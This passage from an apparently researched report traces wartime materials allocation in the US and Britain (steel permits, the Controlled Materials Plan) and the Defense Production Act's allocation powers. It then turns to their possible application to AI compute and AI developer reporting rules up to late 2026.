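| Undesignated | Manufacturers reported their capacity, orders and shipments |
| X | Manufacturers also submitted delivery schedules and could deliver only as the board approved |
| Y | Buyers needed the board's approval before placing an order, and the board could choose the plant |

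The board could "freeze" an approved schedule so that a later buyer with a better rating could not displace the orders already on it. It could also move orders from an overloaded plant to one with spare capacity. But to decide which orders mattered most, officials had to know which ship or tank each part was for. They called in the agencies' representatives to go through manufacturers' order books and justify the entries, but the information was often missing.

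The Component Scheduling Plan of 1 June 1943 tried to link components to the end products they were for. It was voluntary at first and covered a limited number of programmes, including ships, tanks and rubber plants. The main contractor told its subcontractors which contract and end product their parts were for, how many it needed and when. The subcontractors passed the same information to their own suppliers. A maker of motor controls three steps from the shipyard could then tell the War Production Board which ship needed its controls.

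On 17 September the board made these forms compulsory for contractors and subcontractors whenever a claimant agency told them to file, and put the parts concerned into a new Z group. At the same time, it simplified other reporting by moving some X and Y parts to the undesignated group. It also limited its requests for detailed data to producers in the greatest difficulty and to the most critical types and sizes.

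The board ended the Z group in February 1944, after less than five months, because of the paperwork. At the same time, it again cut back the reports on X parts. The board kept the Y procedure, in which it approved orders for the scarcest parts, but applied it to fewer parts.

Both plans used the chain of contracts, so the chain probably does not explain the failure. The metal plan passed down an amount and a number for each of three metals. The component forms had to list quantities, dates and end products for parts that contained other parts, and someone had to revise them whenever a military programme changed. Manufacturers also faced fewer shortages by then. The board wrote in its report for 1944 that parts, which had troubled it for at least half of 1943, appeared to be well under control.

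### Did the plan raise production?

*Full Tide of War* credits the board's controls as a whole with "extraordinary success", and later writers, whose verdicts Landon-Lane and Rockoff collected, gave much of the credit to the Controlled Materials Plan. The journalist Eliot Janeway wrote in 1951 that the plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He pointed out that US production of finished munitions rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. An official Army history compared the launch of the plan to D-Day. Rockoff himself had accepted the usual view in a 1984 book.

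Janeway's comparison uses whole years, but the plan became compulsory in July 1943, halfway through the second of them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used the War Production Board's monthly index of munitions output, which added up physical quantities at fixed prices, usually those of August 1943. By this measure, output in July 1943 had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. They also used quarterly estimates of war output by the economist Simon Kuznets, who adjusted for the inefficiency of new munitions factories. Those estimates rise by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943.

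They then tested whether and when the pace of production changed. For most of the indexes, they compared the average monthly change before and after each possible date and chose the date with the clearest shift. The index for total munitions shifted twice. It rose by about 0.65 points a month until January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and by about 4.35 points a month after that. From December 1943 it fell by 0.77 points a month. None of the seven component indexes sped up when the plan began. Ammunition grew faster from February 1943, but that was two months before even the trial of the plan. A second method, which allows for several shifts at once, gave similar dates for nearly every series.

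Landon-Lane and Rockoff also ran a regression of the monthly percentage growth of munitions output, from January 1942 to its peak, on the number of unemployed workers in the previous month and whether the plan was in force. Growth was faster when there were more unemployed workers to hire. After allowing for this, growth was 1.16 percentage points a month higher under the plan, with a t-statistic of only 0.41. That implies a margin of error from a loss of more than four points a month to a gain of more than six. The regression therefore provides no evidence that the plan helped, but it could easily have missed a large benefit, because output peaked so soon after July 1943 that there were very few months to compare. The dates are much stronger evidence against Janeway.

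### Was metal still scarce?

The plan's own accounts give another reason to doubt that it rescued production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff took these figures for the fourth quarter of 1943 from the board's internal reports:

| Material | Agencies requested | Estimated supply | Board allotted | Agencies passed to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel, million short tons | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
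| Alloy steel, million short tons | 2.94 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 2.42 |
| Copper, million pounds | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Copper-base alloys, million pounds | 2,175 | 1,819 | 1,896 | 1,823 |
| Aluminium, million pounds | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies requested 27.5 per cent more carbon steel than the country was expected to produce. Some of their programmes were too ambitious, and they had reason to exaggerate when they expected a cut. The board allotted them about 85 per cent of their request, which was still more than the expected supply. One of the board's reports suggests that it over-allotted steel to keep pressure on the mills.

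Yet the agencies passed on only about 95 per cent of the carbon steel they received, and less copper and aluminium than the country could supply. Officials called this "allotment attrition", and it probably continued down the chain, with contractors ordering less than their allotments and mills shipping less than the orders. The Army's historian gave four explanations: agencies had overstated their needs, their needs had fallen, they were holding back a reserve, or contractors had found metal elsewhere. Of these, only the desire for a reserve suggests a shortage. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that few people would have let a right to buy steel lapse if it had still been desperately scarce.

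Production figures support them. American copper output peaked in June 1943 and aluminium output in October, and both then declined because buyers ordered less. Steel output peaked in March 1944. But the allotment figures begin only in the third quarter of 1943, so they cannot show how scarce steel was in the spring of 1943.

Large cuts to the agencies' programmes came before the plan's allotments, which weakens the argument that the plan brought about this balance by forcing such cuts. The board was already pressing the armed services to reduce impossible goals in 1942, months before the first allotment. Nelson, who had reasons to play down Eberstadt's work, later argued that the plan acted too late in the process to control production. By the time requests for metal arrived, the agencies had signed their contracts and manufacturers were already looking for supplies.

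Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it unlikely that firms changed their behaviour as soon as the board announced the plan in November 1942, because the board had little credibility at the time and a firm that expected strict rationing had a reason to hoard. Their argument is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of what firms did with their stocks that winter.

The plan might still have saved metal without raising output, but shipyards working for the Maritime Commission show little sign of a lasting saving. They offer the best test because they used a great deal of carbon steel and kept detailed records. Their steel stocks, measured in months of use, fell to their lowest level in August 1943, a month after the plan became compulsory. But stocks had started falling after May, during a push for maximum production, and they later climbed back to about their early wartime levels. If the yards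 had learned from the plan to manage with smaller stocks, stocks should have stayed low. Output per hour of labour rose by about 12 per cent between July and the production peak, but studies of the same records attribute most of the gain to long runs of similar ships.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff offer another explanation for the surge of 1943. The government offered generous terms in 1942, companies rushed to build factories and hire workers, and the weapons appeared once the factories were ready. They compare this rush to the California gold rush. The delay between building factories and producing weapons fits the monthly figures well, but they do not test the comparison as thoroughly as they test the plan.

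Their evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that the plan caused most of the increase between 1942 and 1943, because most of that increase came before the plan. It is weaker on whether the plan directed metal to the right products. The historian Alan Milward suggested that without the plan there would have been too little steel for landing craft, and an index of all ships cannot be used to test that. It is also impossible to compare factories inside the plan with similar ones outside it, because the plan became compulsory across the country in the same month.

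## British raw material controls in the Second World War

The Controlled Materials Plan borrowed from a British system that had been dividing steel among government departments since October 1939. British officials relied less than the Americans on detailed figures from manufacturers and more on men from the steel, timber and metal trades, who ran the offices that issued the permits.

### The controls and the Materials Committee

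The Ministry of Supply equipped the army and managed raw materials for the whole country. It oversaw separate offices called controls, each in charge of one material or a group of materials. In the British official history, *The Control of Raw Materials*, Hurstfield (1953) counts at least eight controls with legal powers at the start of the war, including those for steel, timber, aluminium and wool.

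The government built most of the raw material controls from existing organisations in each trade. Part of the British Iron and Steel Federation, the steelmakers' association, became the Iron and Steel Control, and the federation's chairman, Sir Andrew Duncan, became the first controller. The British Aluminium Company became the Aluminium Control. The Timber Control drew its staff from firms across the trade.

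Pre-war planners had expected only a few materials to run short, so they left each controller to license purchases under general directions from above. In practice, the controller decided which uses were essential. The Timber Control was so strict in the first months of the war that it interrupted essential building work.

The Materials Committee gradually took over these decisions. Every department that used materials had a seat on it, as did the control concerned. The chairman, usually a junior minister, set the allocations, and more senior ministers confirmed them, rarely with changes. The committee was allocating six of the main materials in April 1940 and sixteen by January 1942. It never allocated aluminium, because 95 per cent of the supply in 1940 went into aircraft and the Minister of Aircraft Production could best judge how to share it out.

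The committee gave each department a quantity of steel, timber and cotton. It set quantities of rubber and paper for particular uses instead, with more than a hundred uses for paper, and the control judged whether an application fitted one of those uses.

### Permission to buy steel

A firm that wanted steel had to persuade a government department that its work was essential. If the department agreed, it "sponsored" the firm's application to the Iron and Steel Control, which issued a licence. Hurstfield compares the department's allocation to a bank account and the sponsored applications to cheques.

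Suppose a department has 6,000 tonnes for the quarter and has already sponsored applications for 5,990. A maker of milking machines asks for 20. The department can support half the request, take 10 tonnes back from another firm or ask the committee for more, so the control does not have to decide whether milking machines matter more than ploughs.

Because each licence had a sponsor, officials could add up steel deliveries by the department that had authorised them. Hurstfield gives these shares:

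| Share of steel consumption, per cent | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Supply and War Office | 26.6 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Aircraft Production and Air Ministry | 12.5 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| Admiralty | 10.3 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| Shipbuilding and war transport | 11.3 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Everyone else | 39.3 | 24.9 | 17.4 | 15.2 | 18.6 |

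The figures are a much better guide to who authorised the steel than to how it was used. Some of the steel for shipbuilding and transport must have served civilian purposes, but Hurstfield could not calculate how much, even with free access to official documents. The department examined a firm's purpose before the purchase, but there was less information about what happened afterwards. In August 1940 the House of Commons' Select Committee on National Expenditure complained that control ceased once the Materials Committee had made its allocations.

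### Last quarter's use as a guide

To divide steel among departments, the committee needed to know how much each one required. British officials tried to work this out from the weapons programmes by calculating the metal in each gun or ship. They managed it for simple components but found it close to impossible for a warship, especially when the programme kept changing.

British officials settled for a cruder method, basing each department's share on what its users had consumed in earlier periods. The committee then adjusted the share as needs or supplies changed. In 1942 the American government tried to get a full breakdown from manufacturers, almost certainly through the Production Requirements Plan. A British observer counted 39 complicated questions on the quarterly form and more than 20 on the monthly ones, and wrote that the system "sets up a colossal amount of paperwork".

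Basing allocations on past use saves a lot of paperwork, but it also carries past waste forward, because a department that took too much last quarter has a stronger claim to take too much again. In the first two years of the war, some departments requested and received more material than they could use. Stocks of raw materials rose after the evacuation from Dunkirk in 1940, even though importing was getting harder, which suggests that estimates of minimum needs had been too high. The Ministry of Supply planned to produce 25 to 35 per cent more than an army of 55 divisions required, as insurance against bombing, sinkings and losses in the field.

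Past use was an even worse guide when the government wanted the pattern of use to change. The first scheme for fertilisers gave each buyer a share based on pre-war purchases. But the government was urging farmers at the time to plough up grassland, and those who did needed more fertiliser than they had ever bought.

The controls collected statistics, but the Raw Materials Department made poor use of them. Hurstfield calls the statistical branch the department's "Cinderella" and says it was never properly staffed at the upper levels.

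When Britain and the United States asked New Zealand to control steel, it had to decide how small a holding was worth counting. According to *Control of Steel*, a 1943 newspaper report, anyone who held a ton or more of ordinary steel had to file a return on their stocks. For stainless and alloy steel, the limit was one hundredweight, a twentieth of a ton. A single limit would have either required returns from thousands of holders of ordinary steel or missed small lots of the more valuable kinds.

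### When permits outran the steel

Until April 1940 government departments did not need licences for steel. They sent orders straight to producers, marked with whatever priority they chose, and most private firms that obtained a licence also got the top priority grade. One department wrote to a manufacturer giving certain weapons complete priority, and two days later a different department told it to ignore the letter. There was no limit on the total ordered, so producers had to choose among the orders, and the steel distribution system nearly came to a standstill.

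The Materials Committee responded by limiting the permits. It shortened the steel allocation period from a year to a quarter and barred departments from sponsoring permits for more than their total allocation.

Within weeks the threat of invasion disrupted the new arrangement. Lord Beaverbrook, the Minister of Aircraft Production, insisted that fighter aircraft come before everything else. His ministry and the Ministry of Supply more or less agreed on how much alloy steel and how many forgings each should have over the period, but not on who should have them first. The aircraft orders left one vehicle manufacturer waiting for about half a dozen stamped parts, a very small fraction of the vehicle. Officials elsewhere issued priority certificates for items as minor as mugs.

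In October 1940 the government ruled that priorities had to operate within allocations, so a department could rank its own orders as it liked but could not put them ahead of another department's. By spring 1941 officials had stopped issuing priority directions for raw materials. The committee also made separate allocations for alloy steel, forgings, castings and tinplate, since a department could be well within its total tonnage and still demand more alloy steel than the mills could make.

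Sir Wilfrid Greene, a senior judge who examined the controls that summer, found that the totals were not always binding. Officials cut departments' requests in meetings, based on rough suggestions. Dissatisfied departments appealed to ministers or, in practice, exceeded their allocations.

### Small buyers and their merchants

Draft orders that officials prepared around the Munich crisis of 1938 exempted routine trade from licensing. A supplier could keep delivering without a licence as long as deliveries did not exceed their usual scale. A workshop that normally took two tonnes a month could continue to do so, as could a large factory that took 200. This would have spared the licensing staff many applications in the first weeks, but it exempted regular customers of any size and did not help small firms new to the trade.

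Post-war records give a better idea of how small a steel purchase could be and still need a permit. Hansard (1948), the record of parliamentary debates, mentions an authorisation form for nine hundredweight of steel, about 460 kilograms. If the rules then exempted purchases below some limit, that limit was evidently under nine hundredweight for that kind of steel. The wartime limit may have been different.

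A member of Parliament asked why a company with no workshop in his area held the steel permit. Harold Wilson, the minister responsible, replied that officials had issued it to the company's office and that the factory was some distance away. This was not improper, but anyone checking how the steel was used would have gone to the office instead of the factory.

Farmers needed "M" forms, the steel permits of the time, to get steel bands for concrete silos. In Hansard (1947), the Minister of Agriculture directs them to their county agricultural committees, which could support an application before it went to the ministry. A county committee was far more likely than an official in London to know whether a farm was really building a silo.

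Merchants were the other link to small buyers. The Ministry of Supply's policy was to use existing traders unless this cost substantially more or was less efficient. The Timber Control gave each merchant a quota of the remaining trade. Hansard's *scrap wrought iron* explains that the ministry sold scrap metal directly to steelworks through a non-profit company under the Iron and Steel Control. Merchants also continued to sell scrap, but some small ones complained that a central agency stood between them and the government.

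Merchants' knowledge of their customers did not always help the authorities. In early 1940 some timber merchants refused to sell to firms with government contracts. They were saving their dwindling stocks for regular customers, or delaying sales to spread their profits over a longer period and pay less excess profits tax. The timber shortage held up an ordnance factory. Officials then took the power to requisition stocks, mainly to use as a threat.

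Those merchants were hoarding, which is different from selling steel or timber without a permit. The extent of illegal trade is hard to judge. Hurstfield's index has no entry for prosecutions or for a black market, but this is weak evidence that buyers obeyed the rules, because he wrote a history of policy and left the details of each material to separate studies.

### Controllers from the trade

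In 1940 Greene examined whether men from an industry could control it impartially. He thought there was no practical alternative to using them, because a controller had to know the techniques of the trade and the people in it, and an outsider could not learn these in a few months or, in many cases, a few years. He dismissed the charge of favouritism and judged that small firms were safe under the controllers. He had read a number of complaint files, but he worked informally and did not ask for detailed complaints about individual controls, so his inquiry could easily have missed particular abuses.

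Trade bodies could also get information that the government lacked. Cork users fell into about six groups that had little contact with each other, and for two years officials had no full figures on the groups' consumption. When the Cork Federation, a body of directors from cork firms, began running a voluntary control scheme, the whole industry started sending in detailed statistics for the first time.

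But a manufacturer might be reluctant to open its books to a competitor. In 1942, one control official complained that a colleague responsible for increasing output opposed any step that would not strengthen his own position or companies, and that other companies would not tell him their plans. Firms had also objected to inspection by trade rivals during the First World War. Employing staff from the industry could therefore reduce the need for reports from their friends' firms but make it harder to get honest reports from the rest.

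Pay also raised doubts. Steel firms or their federation paid the staff of the Iron and Steel Control until early 1942, when the staff became temporary civil servants. The Select Committee on National Expenditure praised the control's work in 1943 but described the control as essentially "the personnel of the Iron and Steel Federation in government uniform".

The planners had intended a senior civil servant to work beside each controller. The government instead sent lower-ranking officers, who were good at running an office but lacked the standing to challenge a controller like Duncan. In June 1940 most of the Raw Materials Department moved to Warwick while the minister and his chief advisers stayed in London, and the larger controls became more independent.

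Within the first months, Lord Stamp, the government's economic adviser, noticed that whenever a control adopted a principle for sharing out supplies, it seemed to preserve each firm's existing position. In 1944 the Select Committee found that the chemical controls had on the whole strengthened the largest companies. The Ministry of Supply replied that in wartime it had to give work to firms of proven capacity. It added that many of the paint makers it had recommended keeping open under a plan to concentrate the industry had fewer than ten workers.

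Hurstfield found no evidence that any controller knowingly put his trade before the country. The record better supports the view that controllers were honest than that they were neutral. A controller could follow the rules carefully and still favour established firms, because the figures he had were for those firms' past purchases.

### The American steel mission

In August 1942 the Combined Production and Resources Board, which coordinated British and American war production, sent a mission to Britain to study British steel methods. *Steel Production*, a newspaper report of 9 August, lists steel producers, army and navy officers and government officials among the mission's members. That month *Victory*, an official bulletin of the Office of War Information, reported an American investigation into a suspected black market in steel.

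The board received Gregg and Hayward's *Report on the U.S. Steel Mission to the United Kingdom* at its eighth meeting. The mission was probably the steel committee whose advice, according to *Full Tide of War*, went into the Controlled Materials Plan. It is unclear which features the mission singled out, so its influence has to be judged from the plan itself. Like the British system, the plan charged firms' orders against a department's allocation, but its bills of materials required the kind of detailed calculation that British officials had largely given up.

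## Allocation orders under the Defense Production Act

The American rationing powers of the Second World War were temporary. In September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, Congress enacted much the same powers in the Defense Production Act. The Act lets the president divide a scarce supply by order and attach conditions to each share. Presidents have seldom used this power since the 1950s, but it is probably the most direct legal way for the US government to ration AI compute at home.

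### "Upon such conditions"

The first section of the Act contains the priority power, which requires firms to accept defence orders and fill them first. The section also lets the president divide up materials, facilities and services in whatever way and "upon such conditions" as the president judges necessary for national defence. This clause comes almost word for word from the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which covered only materials and facilities. Congress added services to the Defense Production Act some time after passing it in 1950. That addition makes the Act easier to apply to rented computing power, because the customer never takes delivery of a chip.

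In *Steuart v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court considered how far such conditions could reach. Steuart was a fuel-oil dealer in Washington, D.C. Householders had to give their dealer ration coupons for oil, and the dealer had to give coupons to its supplier to restock, so the coupons also recorded where the oil went. Officials found that Steuart had obtained and delivered oil without coupons, and suspended its right to receive oil for resale.

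The company objected that the suspension was a penalty Congress had never authorised. The Court agreed that officials could not invent penalties, but held that the suspension was a way of allocating oil. It reasoned that a dealer who ignored the quotas was an "inefficient and wasteful conduit", and that the government could send the oil through a more reliable one. The Court added that it would take a different view if a dealer lost its supply for reasons unrelated to distribution.

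Because Congress reused the wording in 1950, the ruling is a good guide to what "conditions" means in the present Act. Under the ruling, officials can impose a sanction that is quicker than a prosecution and falls on someone they can find. Officials had no hope of tracing every household that had received extra oil, but there were far fewer dealers, and each one needed fresh supplies.

### The Korean War controls

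The National Production Authority, part of the Commerce Department, ran most of the controls on materials. Its early orders on metals generally capped a manufacturer's civilian use at a percentage of its use in the first half of 1950. In July 1951 the government revived the Controlled Materials Plan for steel, copper and aluminium. Other orders restricted what manufacturers could make with a material, as Order M-80 did for scarce alloying metals.

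Suppliers and contractors disputed which of them was responsible for the end use. For example, an order might allow nickel plating on aircraft parts but forbid it on car trim. A plating workshop handles the nickel and records how much it uses, but only its customer knows where a fitting will go. The workshop has to question its customers and turn away doubtful work if it is responsible, while making the customer responsible means officials have to check the customer's records as well as the workshop's. The workshop can ask for a signed statement of end use, but the statement proves little unless someone also checks the customer's records.

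Small firms had some protection. When officials allocated a material in the civilian market, the Act required them to leave each part of the trade a fair share, based as far as practicable on what it had received before the war. Like the British reliance on past use, this rule put new firms at a disadvantage because they had no past purchases. The government also kept a hardship account, a reserve of metal for small businesses that the ordinary allotments left short. The Office of Production Management had planned a similar pool shortly before the War Production Board took over its work. With such a reserve, officials examine only the small firms that apply, but firms that do not know about it get no help.

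Congress let price and wage controls lapse in 1953 but kept the powers over priorities and allocation. It also came to require the president to make two findings before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets them out: the material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and there must be no other way to meet defence needs without considerable hardship in the civilian market. An order that only reserved part of one company's output for the military might not need these findings.

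### Set-asides, directives and allotments

Commerce Department regulations now provide for three kinds of allocation order. The examples in the table are invented.

| Order | What it does | Example with rented AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Set-aside | Makes a supplier reserve capacity for rated orders that it has yet to receive | A cloud company keeps 5,000 chips free for defence customers next quarter |
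| Directive | Tells a firm to do something or to refrain from it | The company stops renting chips for advertising systems |
| Allotment | Sets the maximum quantity of an item for a specific use | A laboratory may rent up to 3 million chip-hours for vaccine research |

The set-aside is the easiest to check, because the supplier's records show whether it kept the capacity free. To check the other two examples, officials would also have to know how customers were using the chips.

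Under the regulations, an order must describe the required action in detail and give its start and end dates. The department may allocate only if priority ratings cannot meet defence needs, or if relying on them would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and it may not ration materials or services at the retail level. The current rules therefore prohibit the kind of household rationing that led to the *Steuart* case, although the statute might still permit it.

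Firms must keep records of every transaction covered by the rules for at least three years, in enough detail for an official to tell whether each one complied. They must produce those records on demand and file any further reports the department requires. The Act also allows officials to inspect books and premises. But firms don't file a regular quarterly report like the one large plants filed in 1942, so the department would have to design the forms for each new allocation.

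The small-order exemption in these rules applies only to priority ratings. A buyer does not have to put its rating on an order worth less than $75,000 or half the government's "simplified acquisition threshold", whichever is greater, as long as it can get timely delivery without the rating. That threshold rose to $350,000 in October 2025, so the exemption now applies to orders under $175,000, which would be at most five chips at $30,000 each. Officials who wanted to exempt small users from an allotment would have to write a separate exemption into the allocation order.

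### Masks at the border, 2020

These rules are largely untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, showing that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Presidents more often use the Act to prioritise contracts or pay for new capacity. For example, the law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes a presidential decision to use the Act to finance oil production and refining.

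In a rare exception during the Covid-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued an allocation order in April 2020 to keep respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves in the United States. Customs officers held export shipments while FEMA decided whether to release them, return them for domestic use or buy them under a rated order.

The order let an American manufacturer keep supplying its regular foreign customers if at least 80 per cent of its domestic output of the item had stayed in the country over the previous 12 months. Customs guidance applied the order only to commercial quantities, defined as shipments worth at least $2,500 and containing more than 10,000 units. Officers therefore didn't have to open parcels that families sent to relatives abroad. The threshold also made structuring easy in theory, since an exporter with 100,000 masks could send ten shipments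 of 10,000.

The order was fairly simple to administer because it applied at the border. FEMA needed to know which shipments were about to leave, but not who had masks or who was using them. For the same reason, the order could not direct masks to the hospitals that needed them most. A shipment that customs turned back might go to a hospital or to a reseller's warehouse. Although the order was fairly simple, the Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA said it may not have had enough trained staff to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic.

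### Buying chips or compelling a company

An allocation of AI compute under the Act is still hypothetical. A proposal from Vanderbilt University would have the government acquire its own GPUs, the chips most used for AI. With a priority rating, it could move ahead of other buyers. As the owner, it could choose who uses the chips and measure their consumption from its own systems, without demanding reports from a cloud company. It would still have to pay for the chips. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 defence budget.

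The legal argument of 2026 was about whether the Act could force a company to change the terms on which it supplies an AI model. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 24 February the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Biden administration had already used the Act to demand reports from AI developers, but forcing a company to change its terms would have gone much further.

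Rozenshtein thinks the answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. If it demands Claude without the contractual restrictions, it can argue that the model is the same and only the terms differ, and that the Act's language on conditions lets it set those terms. Anthropic can reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations generally let a company reject a rated order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Baker's reading of the statute also favours the company, since he argues that Congress would have to state clearly that firms must make products they do not ordinarily sell. But FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Act more broadly. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though he thinks the broad allocation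 language arguably favours the government.

He thinks a demand to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and if training decisions count as expression, the order might also violate the First Amendment.

In *Steuart*, officials imposed conditions to control what happened to oil after delivery. In 2026 the government instead argued for using its power over conditions to remove a supplier's limits on how its product was used. If it succeeded, the supplier would lose its contractual grounds for objecting to the customer's use, and probably much of its reason to check it.

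An order that divided cloud capacity among customers would be easier to defend legally, because the companies already rent out chips as a service. A dispute would more likely be about fairness between providers, or about whether renting a few chips to a small firm counts as retail trade.

### What an allotment of cloud capacity would have to record

The following example is entirely invented. Suppose the Commerce Department allocates 10,000 H100s at one cloud company for the 90 days from 1 January to 31 March 2027. Running day and night, they provide 21.6 million chip-hours. Six large laboratories get 3 million each, and 900 small research teams get 4,000 each, which is slightly less than two chips running continuously. The order for one large laboratory might look like this:

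| Subject | What the order specifies | What someone has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 3 million H100 chip-hours | Cloud company: hours reserved and hours used |
| Recipient | The laboratory and its related companies | Cloud company: every account charged to the allotment |
| Use | Vaccine research | Laboratory: its projects and the hours spent on each |
| Transfers | Named contractors only | Laboratory: how many hours it passed to each contractor |
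| Unused time | Returns to the common pool after 24 hours | Cloud company: hours released, every day |

The unit has to include time, because TPP alone is the same whether a customer rents a chip for an hour or keeps it all quarter. If the cloud company substitutes another type of chip, the order also needs a conversion rate, and H100-equivalents would be the obvious choice.

Unused computing time needs its own rule because it can't be stored. Steel that a wartime contractor left unclaimed was still available to someone else. If a laboratory reserves 3 million chip-hours and uses 2.1 million, the other 900,000 are lost unless the cloud company can release them beforehand. A quarterly report would come months too late to prevent the loss.

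Counting the hours would be much easier than counting steel because the cloud company already meters its customers to bill them. It could report usage for all 900 small teams, which together hold a sixth of the supply, without asking them to fill in a form. The department could exempt these teams from project reports and still know how much each had used. It could then examine a random sample of their projects to estimate how common misuse was.

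The meter would not show whether the work was vaccine research. Officials could compare a laboratory's project reports with the size and timing of its computing jobs, and question staff if the two did not match. But a laboratory can comply exactly with the terms of an allotment and still defeat the allotment's purpose. Suppose it was already using 2 million chip-hours a quarter on vaccines with its own chips. It moves that work to the allotted capacity and uses its own chips to train an advertising model. Its reports are all true, but only a third of the allotment has gone into additional vaccine research. The department would need to know the laboratory's computing power from every source to notice this, much as wartime officials needed to know a factory's stocks before they could judge its request for copper.

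*Steuart* suggests that the department could stop supplying a reseller that ignored its customers' limits. The Act also now requires that small businesses receive, as far as practicable, a fair share of an allocated material in proportion to what they normally obtain, with special consideration for emerging firms. A company that had just started renting chips would have a better claim under that rule than it would have had in 1950, though lawyers might dispute whether rented computing time counts as a "material".

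### Renewed until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act's powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A clause in a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to 11 December. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In early December 2026 the allocation power is still in force, but it will lapse within days unless Congress acts again.

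As of 3 December, Congress had not settled what would follow the stopgap, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House has asked for another short-term measure, which it said could run through 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A new funding law would renew the Act only if it included a similar clause. Congress has reauthorised parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but it let them lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Such short renewals make the Act a weak basis for conditions that must last for a chip's lifetime.

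The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a House bill, would extend the powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Representative Warren Davidson also proposed attaching it to the annual defence policy bill, in an *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). The defence bill was still unfinished in early December.

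The bill would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Now the president need only judge that using them would promote national defence. The change would prevent a president from using them in an ordinary contract dispute without first declaring an emergency. That requirement might not be much of an obstacle, since the president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

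The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The increase would matter to a small firm but little to a large cloud company, since $100,000 is about the price of three chips. The bill would forbid the president to use the Act's information powers to obtain sensitive personal details, which might complicate checks on individuals who rent compute in their own names. A new subcommittee would study how emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors, affect national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes no new rule on how to allocate computing power or verify its use, so the Commerce Department would still have to decide how to do both.

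## Reporting duties for AI developers and cloud providers, 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to demand information from AI developers without allocating anything to them. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

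### Fifteen companies and 5,000 hours

BIS began with a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed to make the reports quarterly, in a draft rule that appeared in the Federal Register (2024). Either of two activities would trigger a report:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second.

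The minimum link speed distinguishes machines that can work together on one model from independent servers in the same building. The order had set it at 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising it. Unlike TPP, the cluster threshold ignored bit length. About 50,500 H100s reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, but it takes about 101,000 at 16 bits. A company with 70,000 could therefore have used the 16-bit figure to argue that it had nothing to report.

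A company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any such activity in the past quarter and any planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the training and its protection against attack, who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. BIS wanted to know, for example, whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons or could copy itself. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

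BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. With so few reports, BIS could question each company in detail, which the wartime officials could not do. The thresholds also exempted small developers without a separate rule, since none could pay for such a large training run. The exception was models trained mainly on biological sequences, which BIS planned to survey separately, starting at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

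Officials would have learned more from the reports about models than about who was using the chips. A cloud company would have reported its cluster's location and computing power, but BIS's list of topics did not include the customers renting it. The rule would also have applied only to American citizens, residents and organisations, and to individuals in the United States, so a foreign company renting American chips from abroad would have had nothing to file.

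President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as a later notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms. BIS had not yet finalized the quarterly rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the power in the Act, so a president could restore the duty by another order while the Act remains in force. The usefulness of the 2024 survey is hard to judge because the answers are confidential.

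### Asking cloud companies to identify foreign customers

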